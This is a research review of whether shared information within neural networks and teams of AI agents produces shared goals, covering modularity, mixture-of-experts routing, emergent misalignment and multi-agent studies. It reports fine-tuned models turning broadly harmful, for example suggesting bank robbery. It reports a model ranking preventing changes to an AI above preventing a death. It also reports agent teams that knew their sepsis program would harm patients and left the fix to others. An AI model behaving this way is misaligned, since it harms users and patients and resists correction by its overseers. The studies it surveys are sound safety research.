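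Specialization could also change partway through a task. In networks with many connections between the modules, it dropped sharply as soon as the modules began to communicate. If the pictures were noisy, it kept falling, because each further exchange gave the modules new information.

### Networks that pay for connections

Biologists had long suspected that brains are modular because connections take resources to build and maintain. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this by simulating evolution. Their networks received eight pixels as input and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right. The best networks produced the most copies, with random changes, for 25,000 generations.

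Networks selected only for performance ended with a Q of 0.18. When selection also favored shorter connections a quarter of the time, Q was 0.42. In 56% of these runs, the best division of the network put the left and right pixels in separate modules, which never happened when selection was for performance alone. After the task changed from "both sides" to "either side", the modular networks typically needed 3 generations to solve the new task, compared with 65 for the others.

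Many networks without modules could also do the original task perfectly, so selection for performance alone did not favor modules, even though the task divided neatly into two halves.

Ordinary training of language models doesn't penalize connections either. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that standard methods tend not to find modular solutions, even for modular tasks. Adding noise that grew with a neuron's activity, or an equivalent penalty on activity, produced modules. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) similarly reports that in networks trained by trial and error, modules were much less isolated without a penalty on connections.

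Those results concern connections, while Han and colleagues measured which neurons contribute to which tasks. A language model can have specialized neurons without structurally separate modules, and the boundaries between GPT-2's communities of attention heads are quite open.

### Experts and routers

Many current models have divisions built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons in a layer form groups called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. The layer adds the weighted sum

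y = Σ wᵢEᵢ(x)

to the residual stream, where x is what the layer reads, Eᵢ(x) is the output of a selected expert and wᵢ is its weight. A selected expert can read from the whole stream at that position, but it can't read positions that the router assigns to other experts. The design therefore restricts access without making the channel narrower.

Despite their name, the experts in ordinary models rarely specialize in one subject, such as mathematics or law. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed three models with 64 or 128 experts per layer. Whatever the subject, a "standing committee" of two to five experts often received about half of the total weight in a layer, and in one case 70.5%. Disabling the committee in a single layer of one model reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare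 this with disabling other experts used equally often. They also normally recorded the weights at the last token of an exam question. That token may well be the same in every subject, so they may have overestimated how much different subjects rely on the same experts.

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect routing to follow human categories unless training explicitly encourages it. *RouterInterp* (2026) suggests that each expert handles a scattered set of very narrow topics, much as a single direction in superposition can represent several unrelated features.

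Zhou and colleagues reconcile some of these findings by looking at the neurons inside the experts. For each domain, such as medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. The selections from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58% to 74%, compared with 15% to 24% for different domains and about 6% by chance. Most of the neurons selected for only one domain were in 13% to 23% of the experts, but those experts also contained neurons selected for other domains.

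Training can make the division of a model into experts more meaningful. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, one of which was always active. During training, the router chose a limited pool of experts for each document, and all tokens in the document had to use experts from that pool. The model developed groups of experts for topics such as health or US politics, even though nobody had labeled the documents by topic. In a standard model trained on the same data, the groups corresponded to types of words, such as prepositions.

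Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about 3. The same reductions lowered the standard model's accuracy by 10 and 15 points. With all experts available, EMO performed about as well as the standard model, though it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five sets of tests.

### Are these groups like departments?

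Parts of a network can specialize even when the channels between them are wide. Han and colleagues suggest that they do so because specialization prevents interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to follow the grammar, rule out suspects, infer motives and work out the path of a bullet, all at once. If different neurons do these jobs, their signals are less likely to interfere with each other, and training that improves the model's predictions about bullets is less likely to worsen its predictions about motives. The study did not test this explanation, but it fits the finding that neurons separate most clearly for languages and code, which have little in common.

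This also makes the results from the two small modules less surprising. Both had to recognize digits, often had more neurons than they needed, and benefited little from excluding information about the other digit. A moderately wide channel therefore made them less specialized. In a large language model, the tasks differ more and far more features compete for neurons, so some specialization can persist even though all the neurons write to the same stream.

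The resulting division of labor resembles a firm's in some ways, since firms also have specialists and a few people whom everyone needs. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) similarly reports a small set of neurons that stay highly active across very different tasks. EMO's groups of experts are the closest to departments, since a developer can keep the ones for mathematics and remove most of the others, much as a firm can sell a division. When Wang, Bhagia and Min trained 32 experts separately and put them back into the full model, the model improved but did not do as well as the 32 experts on their own.

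But besides a specialty, members of a department usually share a manager, a budget and files that outsiders can't open. In ordinary transformers, the specialized neurons are mixed in with the rest. Han and colleagues found the neurons for different domains in the same layers, and Armstrong and colleagues found neurons that favored a particular language in every block of 128 consecutive neurons. Neurons for one domain can also use the output of earlier neurons for another.

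Unlike groups of neurons, departments also have their own targets. The pump maker's divisions pursued separate aims when the firm charged them for different costs, while ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce the same prediction error. This could change if developers start to train groups of experts separately, on different data and with different objectives, before combining them. Even with a wide residual stream, such a model would be more like a company assembled through mergers.

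The experiments measured what existing models could do after researchers disabled some neurons, but not what goals the models pursued. In two of Han and colleagues' social tasks, for instance, the model judges whether an action is moral or socially appropriate. A model with the relevant neurons disabled may call it acceptable to let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake, but nobody tested whether it would also be more willing to shift blame itself.

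## Whether shared information produces shared goals

The last premise of the bandwidth argument is that subunits come to share goals when information flows freely between them. Information flow and goals can vary separately, so there are four combinations of free or restricted flow with shared or differing goals.

| Channel | Aims | Everyday example | Example among firms and AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
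| Wide | Same | Two pilots landing a plane with the same instruments in front of them | Copies of one model that read each other's internal states |
| Wide | Different | The buyer and seller of a house, who know each other's price limits | A network whose values depend on the context |
| Narrow | Same | Two search parties without radios, looking for the same hiker | Copies of one model that exchange messages |
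| Narrow | Different | Two fishing fleets that share a bay and never speak | Departments of a large firm |

If the premise is right, the second combination won't last, because the parties' aims will converge as they learn about each other. The house sale is a counterexample. Knowing each other's limits helps the two sides reach a deal, but the seller still wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one.

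### How a wide channel could settle a conflict

Suppose a user shows a language model the dull first chapter of a novel. In the terms of shard theory, the model might have one shard that favors pleasing the user and another that favors accurate feedback. Each shard gives every possible reply a score from 0 to 5, and the total for reply a is

S(a) = g₁u₁(a) + g₂u₂(a),

where u₁ and u₂ are the two scores, and g₁ and g₂ are the strengths of the shards in the current context.

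| Reply | Score for pleasing | Score for accuracy | Total at equal strengths (1 and 1) | Total in a friendly chat (5 and 1) | Total in an editing program (1 and 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Blunt criticism | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Tactful criticism | 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 24 |

The best argument that shared information produces shared goals applies when the two shards are equally strong. If each shard could pass on only its top-ranked reply, the model would have to choose between praise and blunt criticism. In a transformer, later layers can read both influences before the model picks a token, so they can act on the conflict. The model can then find the tactful reply, which neither shard ranks first. Because the network produces only one output, its choices look like those of a system with a single aim that mixes the aims of both shards.

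But the strengths of shards depend on the context. In the friendly chat, praise beats tactful criticism by 25 to 24, while in the editing program, blunt criticism beats tactful criticism. Both influences affect the model's choice each time, but no fixed mix of the two aims would produce both choices.

If the model were tactful both times, each shard would score 8 in total instead of 5, so two people in this position would probably make a deal. But each conversation has its own residual stream, which can't carry a deal to the other conversation, however wide it is. A shard that is inactive in a context also writes little or nothing to the stream there, so the other parts have little or nothing to take into account. And a part that can read another's influence may cancel it instead of accommodating it.

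### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Training that changes one of a network's values can also change others, which suggests that the values are not separate from each other. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

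*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as educational. The broad change therefore seems to depend on what the code implies about its author. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, and alignment fell in all four.

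In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced the effect to directions inside the network. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for instance, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

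They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features, to find what had changed. They tested the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did the same in four open-weight models, where adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

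Nadaf experimented on the residual stream of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read identical answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. The resulting differences in the stream pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then removed these directions from the stream throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The share of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. However, with the original directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior, so it isn't clear that they are specifically responsible for misalignment spreading beyond that behavior.

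This is some of the best evidence that a shared channel can coordinate a network's behavior, but it doesn't show that the channel has to be wide. A single direction carries one number per token position, or at most 16 bits, and a company could send every employee 16 bits a day. The network is unusual in that so many of its parts read the same direction and change what they do in a similar way.

### Where the change stops

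The spread of misalignment is also less general than the early results suggested. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models from several families on harmful data and tested them on 822 questions that could plausibly draw harmful answers. For each question, they measured how far the original model's internal activity on that question was from its average activity on the training prompts. The greater this distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, at the layer where it was strongest.

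The format of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average. In one model, the misalignment directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

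This seems to conflict with Nadaf's result, in which code shared its directions with the other subjects. But Nadaf found those directions by changing the instructions to a model that had not had any harmful fine-tuning, and the three misaligned models Nadaf borrowed from other researchers had all been trained on bad advice. There is therefore fairly good evidence that different kinds of bad advice change a model in similar ways, but it is less clear whether insecure code changes it in the same way.

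*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment spreads more easily between subjects than between tasks. A model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject tends to be a bad tutor in others, but the training has a much weaker effect when the model critiques something instead.

Dubiński and colleagues found an even sharper boundary when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. With 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25.0% when the same questions came with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

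A second experiment used 6,000 recipes, some of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. After training on a version in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

This dependence on context is close to what shard theory describes. It also complicates an OpenAI result, in which Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues gave their insecure-code models up to 10,000 harmless examples, and the models could still be misaligned when a prompt resembled the coding data. The harmless examples had made the misalignment depend on context instead of removing it.

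### Do a model's values change with the task?

Harmful fine-tuning is an unusual intervention, so it may not say much about the values of ordinary models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, make the best case that those values form a coherent system. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted an average value μ and a spread σ to each outcome, so that a model prefers x to y with probability

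P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The larger the model, the better a single set of values predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%.

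These models made their choices in response to a bare question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model makes the same choice as part of a task. They used 50 outcomes and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked each question on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. This experiment and a study of how the models rank countries produced over 1.2 million choices.

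The broad order of the outcomes barely changed. The correlation between a model's rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, and a nuclear war ranked as much worse than losing some money in every context. The finer distinctions were less stable, and on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues also compared how much a model valued one outcome relative to another in five contexts. This ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55 between two contexts. Between the two most extreme contexts, it differed by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

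These results can be partly explained without any change in values. A speechwriter who works for two politicians writes different things for each without changing their own mind, and a model may likewise give the answer that would be likely in a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this explanation from a change in values. The difference may not matter much to users, because the model's actions serve different priorities either way.

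Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least. Greater capability therefore didn't make values more stable between tasks, though it did come with fewer contradictions in the bare questions of Mazeika and colleagues. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes a model's values as a distribution with a stable center, around which its expressed values shift with context. A model can be nearly consistent within one context and still have different priorities in another, as in the example of the novel.

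### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Anthropic's test of the hot mess theory asked how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is correct, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model that consistently pursues a wrong goal should have low incoherence, like the first model.

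Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

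Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but somewhat less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these transformers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

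This is evidence against expecting capable models to fail by consistently pursuing one wrong goal, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of a wide channel. The 30 answers came from separate runs, and each run could have been internally unified but diverged from the others when the program randomly picked a token. A long chain of thought contains more of these random picks. It also depends on written tokens, so a defender of the bandwidth argument can blame the incoherence on that narrow channel. Models that feed their internal state back would be a good test of this defense, but the study did not include any.

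Most of the tasks had correct answers, and the models' training gave them no particular reason to prefer wrong ones. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate when developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective. A capable model might then do the wrong thing very consistently.

### Training as a rival explanation

Even if a neural network had perfectly unified goals, they might come from the single training objective that shapes all its parts rather than from the high bandwidth between them. Two copies of a model on unconnected computers have the same values, to whatever extent the model has any, though they exchange no information.

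The way misalignment spreads fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave higher scores to bad advice. A score contains far less information than a written example, yet the model became broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites a related finding that a broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. If so, training can change behavior in many areas at once because that is the simplest way to reduce the error.

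Some broad changes in a model's behavior occur without further training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), models received harmful financial or sports advice in a prompt and then answered unrelated questions. Presenting the advice as examples to continue produced about 30 percentage points more misalignment than presenting the same text as documents. The models' weights were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the network processed the prompt. Earlier training had presumably taught the models to continue a pattern of examples, so training and communication within the network both contributed.

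Researchers could separate the two causes by training networks on the same objective with channels of different widths, or by giving the parts of a network different objectives while keeping the channel the same. They would then need to measure whether the network's choices serve the same aims in different contexts. The experiment with two modules of 25 neurons varied the channel this way, but it measured specialization instead of goals.

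### Firms staffed by copies

Groups of AI agents make it easier to consider shared aims and communication separately. Copies of one model have the same weights, but their developer decides how they communicate.

Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AI could run much larger firms than people can. Large firms have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, so at some size firms stop growing. Dai attributes many of these costs to differences in values. Firms have to monitor employees whose goals differ from the firm's, and they miss good opportunities because people with different interests can't trust each other's information. If all the workers were AIs aligned with the chief executive, these costs would almost disappear. Dai concludes that it might even be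 most efficient for copies of one AI to control the whole economy.

A commenter with experience of large companies objected that their own aims had never been the problem. The company's plan, as far as there was one, was so large and complicated that they found it hard to understand. Communicating such a plan could still take a lot of effort even if everyone wanted the same thing.

Dai answered that a firm of aligned workers would not need to communicate the whole plan. It could run each division almost like a separate company, while a chief executive looks for the rare cases where coordination would help. This is plausible for a conglomerate that owns a bakery and a shipyard, but it would work less well for the pump maker, whose two divisions lose money every year they don't know what each other's customers want. The commenter later agreed that differing interests are probably the larger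 problem, while Dai remained somewhat uncertain.

Dai's argument supports the claim that AI firms would be unified, but not the premise that shared information produces shared goals. The workers in Dai's firm have the same goals because their developer made them that way, and they would keep those goals even if their computers could no longer communicate. If Dai is right about why human firms are inefficient, the second premise of the bandwidth argument is also weaker, because differing values would cause more of the inefficiency than narrow channels do.

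Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* relies on both causes. In its scenario, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies would have no private interests, and a central "mega-Sundar" would learn from everything they saw. They would also exchange internal states instead of words, which Patel expects to eliminate nearly all miscommunication. Patel gives only a 25% chance that firms of advanced AIs will work roughly this way, and adds that communicating in tokens might be useful because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight.

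Patel also expects many of the copies to be highly specialized, which could undermine their common aims. Training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it behave somewhat differently as an agent, and training other models on bad financial advice has had similar effects. A firm that trains one copy on aggressive sales calls and another on safety inspections can't assume that both still have the original's values. Exchanging internal states would help the copies learn what the others know, but they might still disagree about whether to ship the pumps.

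### Agent teams and the sepsis test

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Transcripts suggested that agents given a small part of the task overlooked constraints on the whole task.

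In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. That costs at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program never treats anyone by mistake, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

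Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, all running on the same model. The programmers could read shared files but could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's, a difference of about 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

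More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They used a language model to check whether any agent in the sepsis task transcripts tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. The average gap across models was 24.1 points, and it shrank when they accounted for these behaviors.

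| Behaviors accounted for | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 |
| Testing | 18.4 |
| Testing and discovering harm | 16.8 |
| Testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 |

The three behaviors account for 84% of the gap. Testing and discovery, which concern what the agents knew, account for about 30%, and attempts to fix the program account for more than half. The division isn't exact, because an agent can't fix a harm that nobody has discovered, but it suggests that better information would solve only part of the problem. Some agents knew about the harm and treated it as outside their assignment, like an operator who sees the leaking seals on line 3 and assumes that quality control will deal with them.

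Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to improve the teams. They tested a wider channel directly by giving all nine agents a group chat. On average, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 12.5 points, about half of the gap, but the effect varied widely between models and could be due to chance. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the share by 26.4 points. Adding a document with safety requirements raised it by 31.8 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

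The agents in these teams shared the same model and had no conflicting instructions, but the programs they wrote gave lower priority to patients' lives than a single agent's did. Sharing a model therefore didn't guarantee that a team would pursue the same priorities as one agent. The low score partly reflects untested code rather than the teams' goals, but it does measure how a team trades one aim against another, while most studies of agent teams measure only how often they succeed.

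### Sending internal states instead of text

The agents in these teams still communicated through messages and files. Some newer systems communicate through the key-value cache instead of text. This cache stores what a model's attention heads can read from earlier token positions.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) connected pairs of different models. A small network translates the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second model's own cache. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate on average when it received a partner's cache this way than when it received text from the same partner. Sharing the cache was also faster. In one setup, adding it took 90 milliseconds, while writing 80 tokens of advice took 1,312.

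In one pairing, the first model often ignored instructions and scored only 1% on a general knowledge test. The second scored 36% alone and 44% with the first model's cache, so it gained useful information without starting to ignore instructions. This is a small example of one model passing information to another without passing on a habit, though following a test's instructions isn't much of a goal, and the second model did about as well with text instead of the cache.

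*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model pass their caches to each other without translation. In one version, the copies act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy feeds its top-layer state back into the first layer for up to 80 steps, then passes its cache to the next, and only the solver writes text. On nine tests of mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than the alternatives and used 71% to 84% fewer tokens. The benefit varied between tests, and on one easy science test LatentMAS did slightly worse than a team that used text.

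Both studies measured accuracy and speed, and LatentMAS also counted tokens, but neither measured goals. Every agent in LatentMAS worked towards the same correct answer, so their goals could hardly conflict. A better test would give the sepsis task to a team whose programmers receive each other's caches. If each programmer then took responsibility for the whole program, as a single agent does, the result would support the premise. If a programmer could read everything the others had computed and still left a known harm for someone else to fix, a lack of information would not explain that choice.
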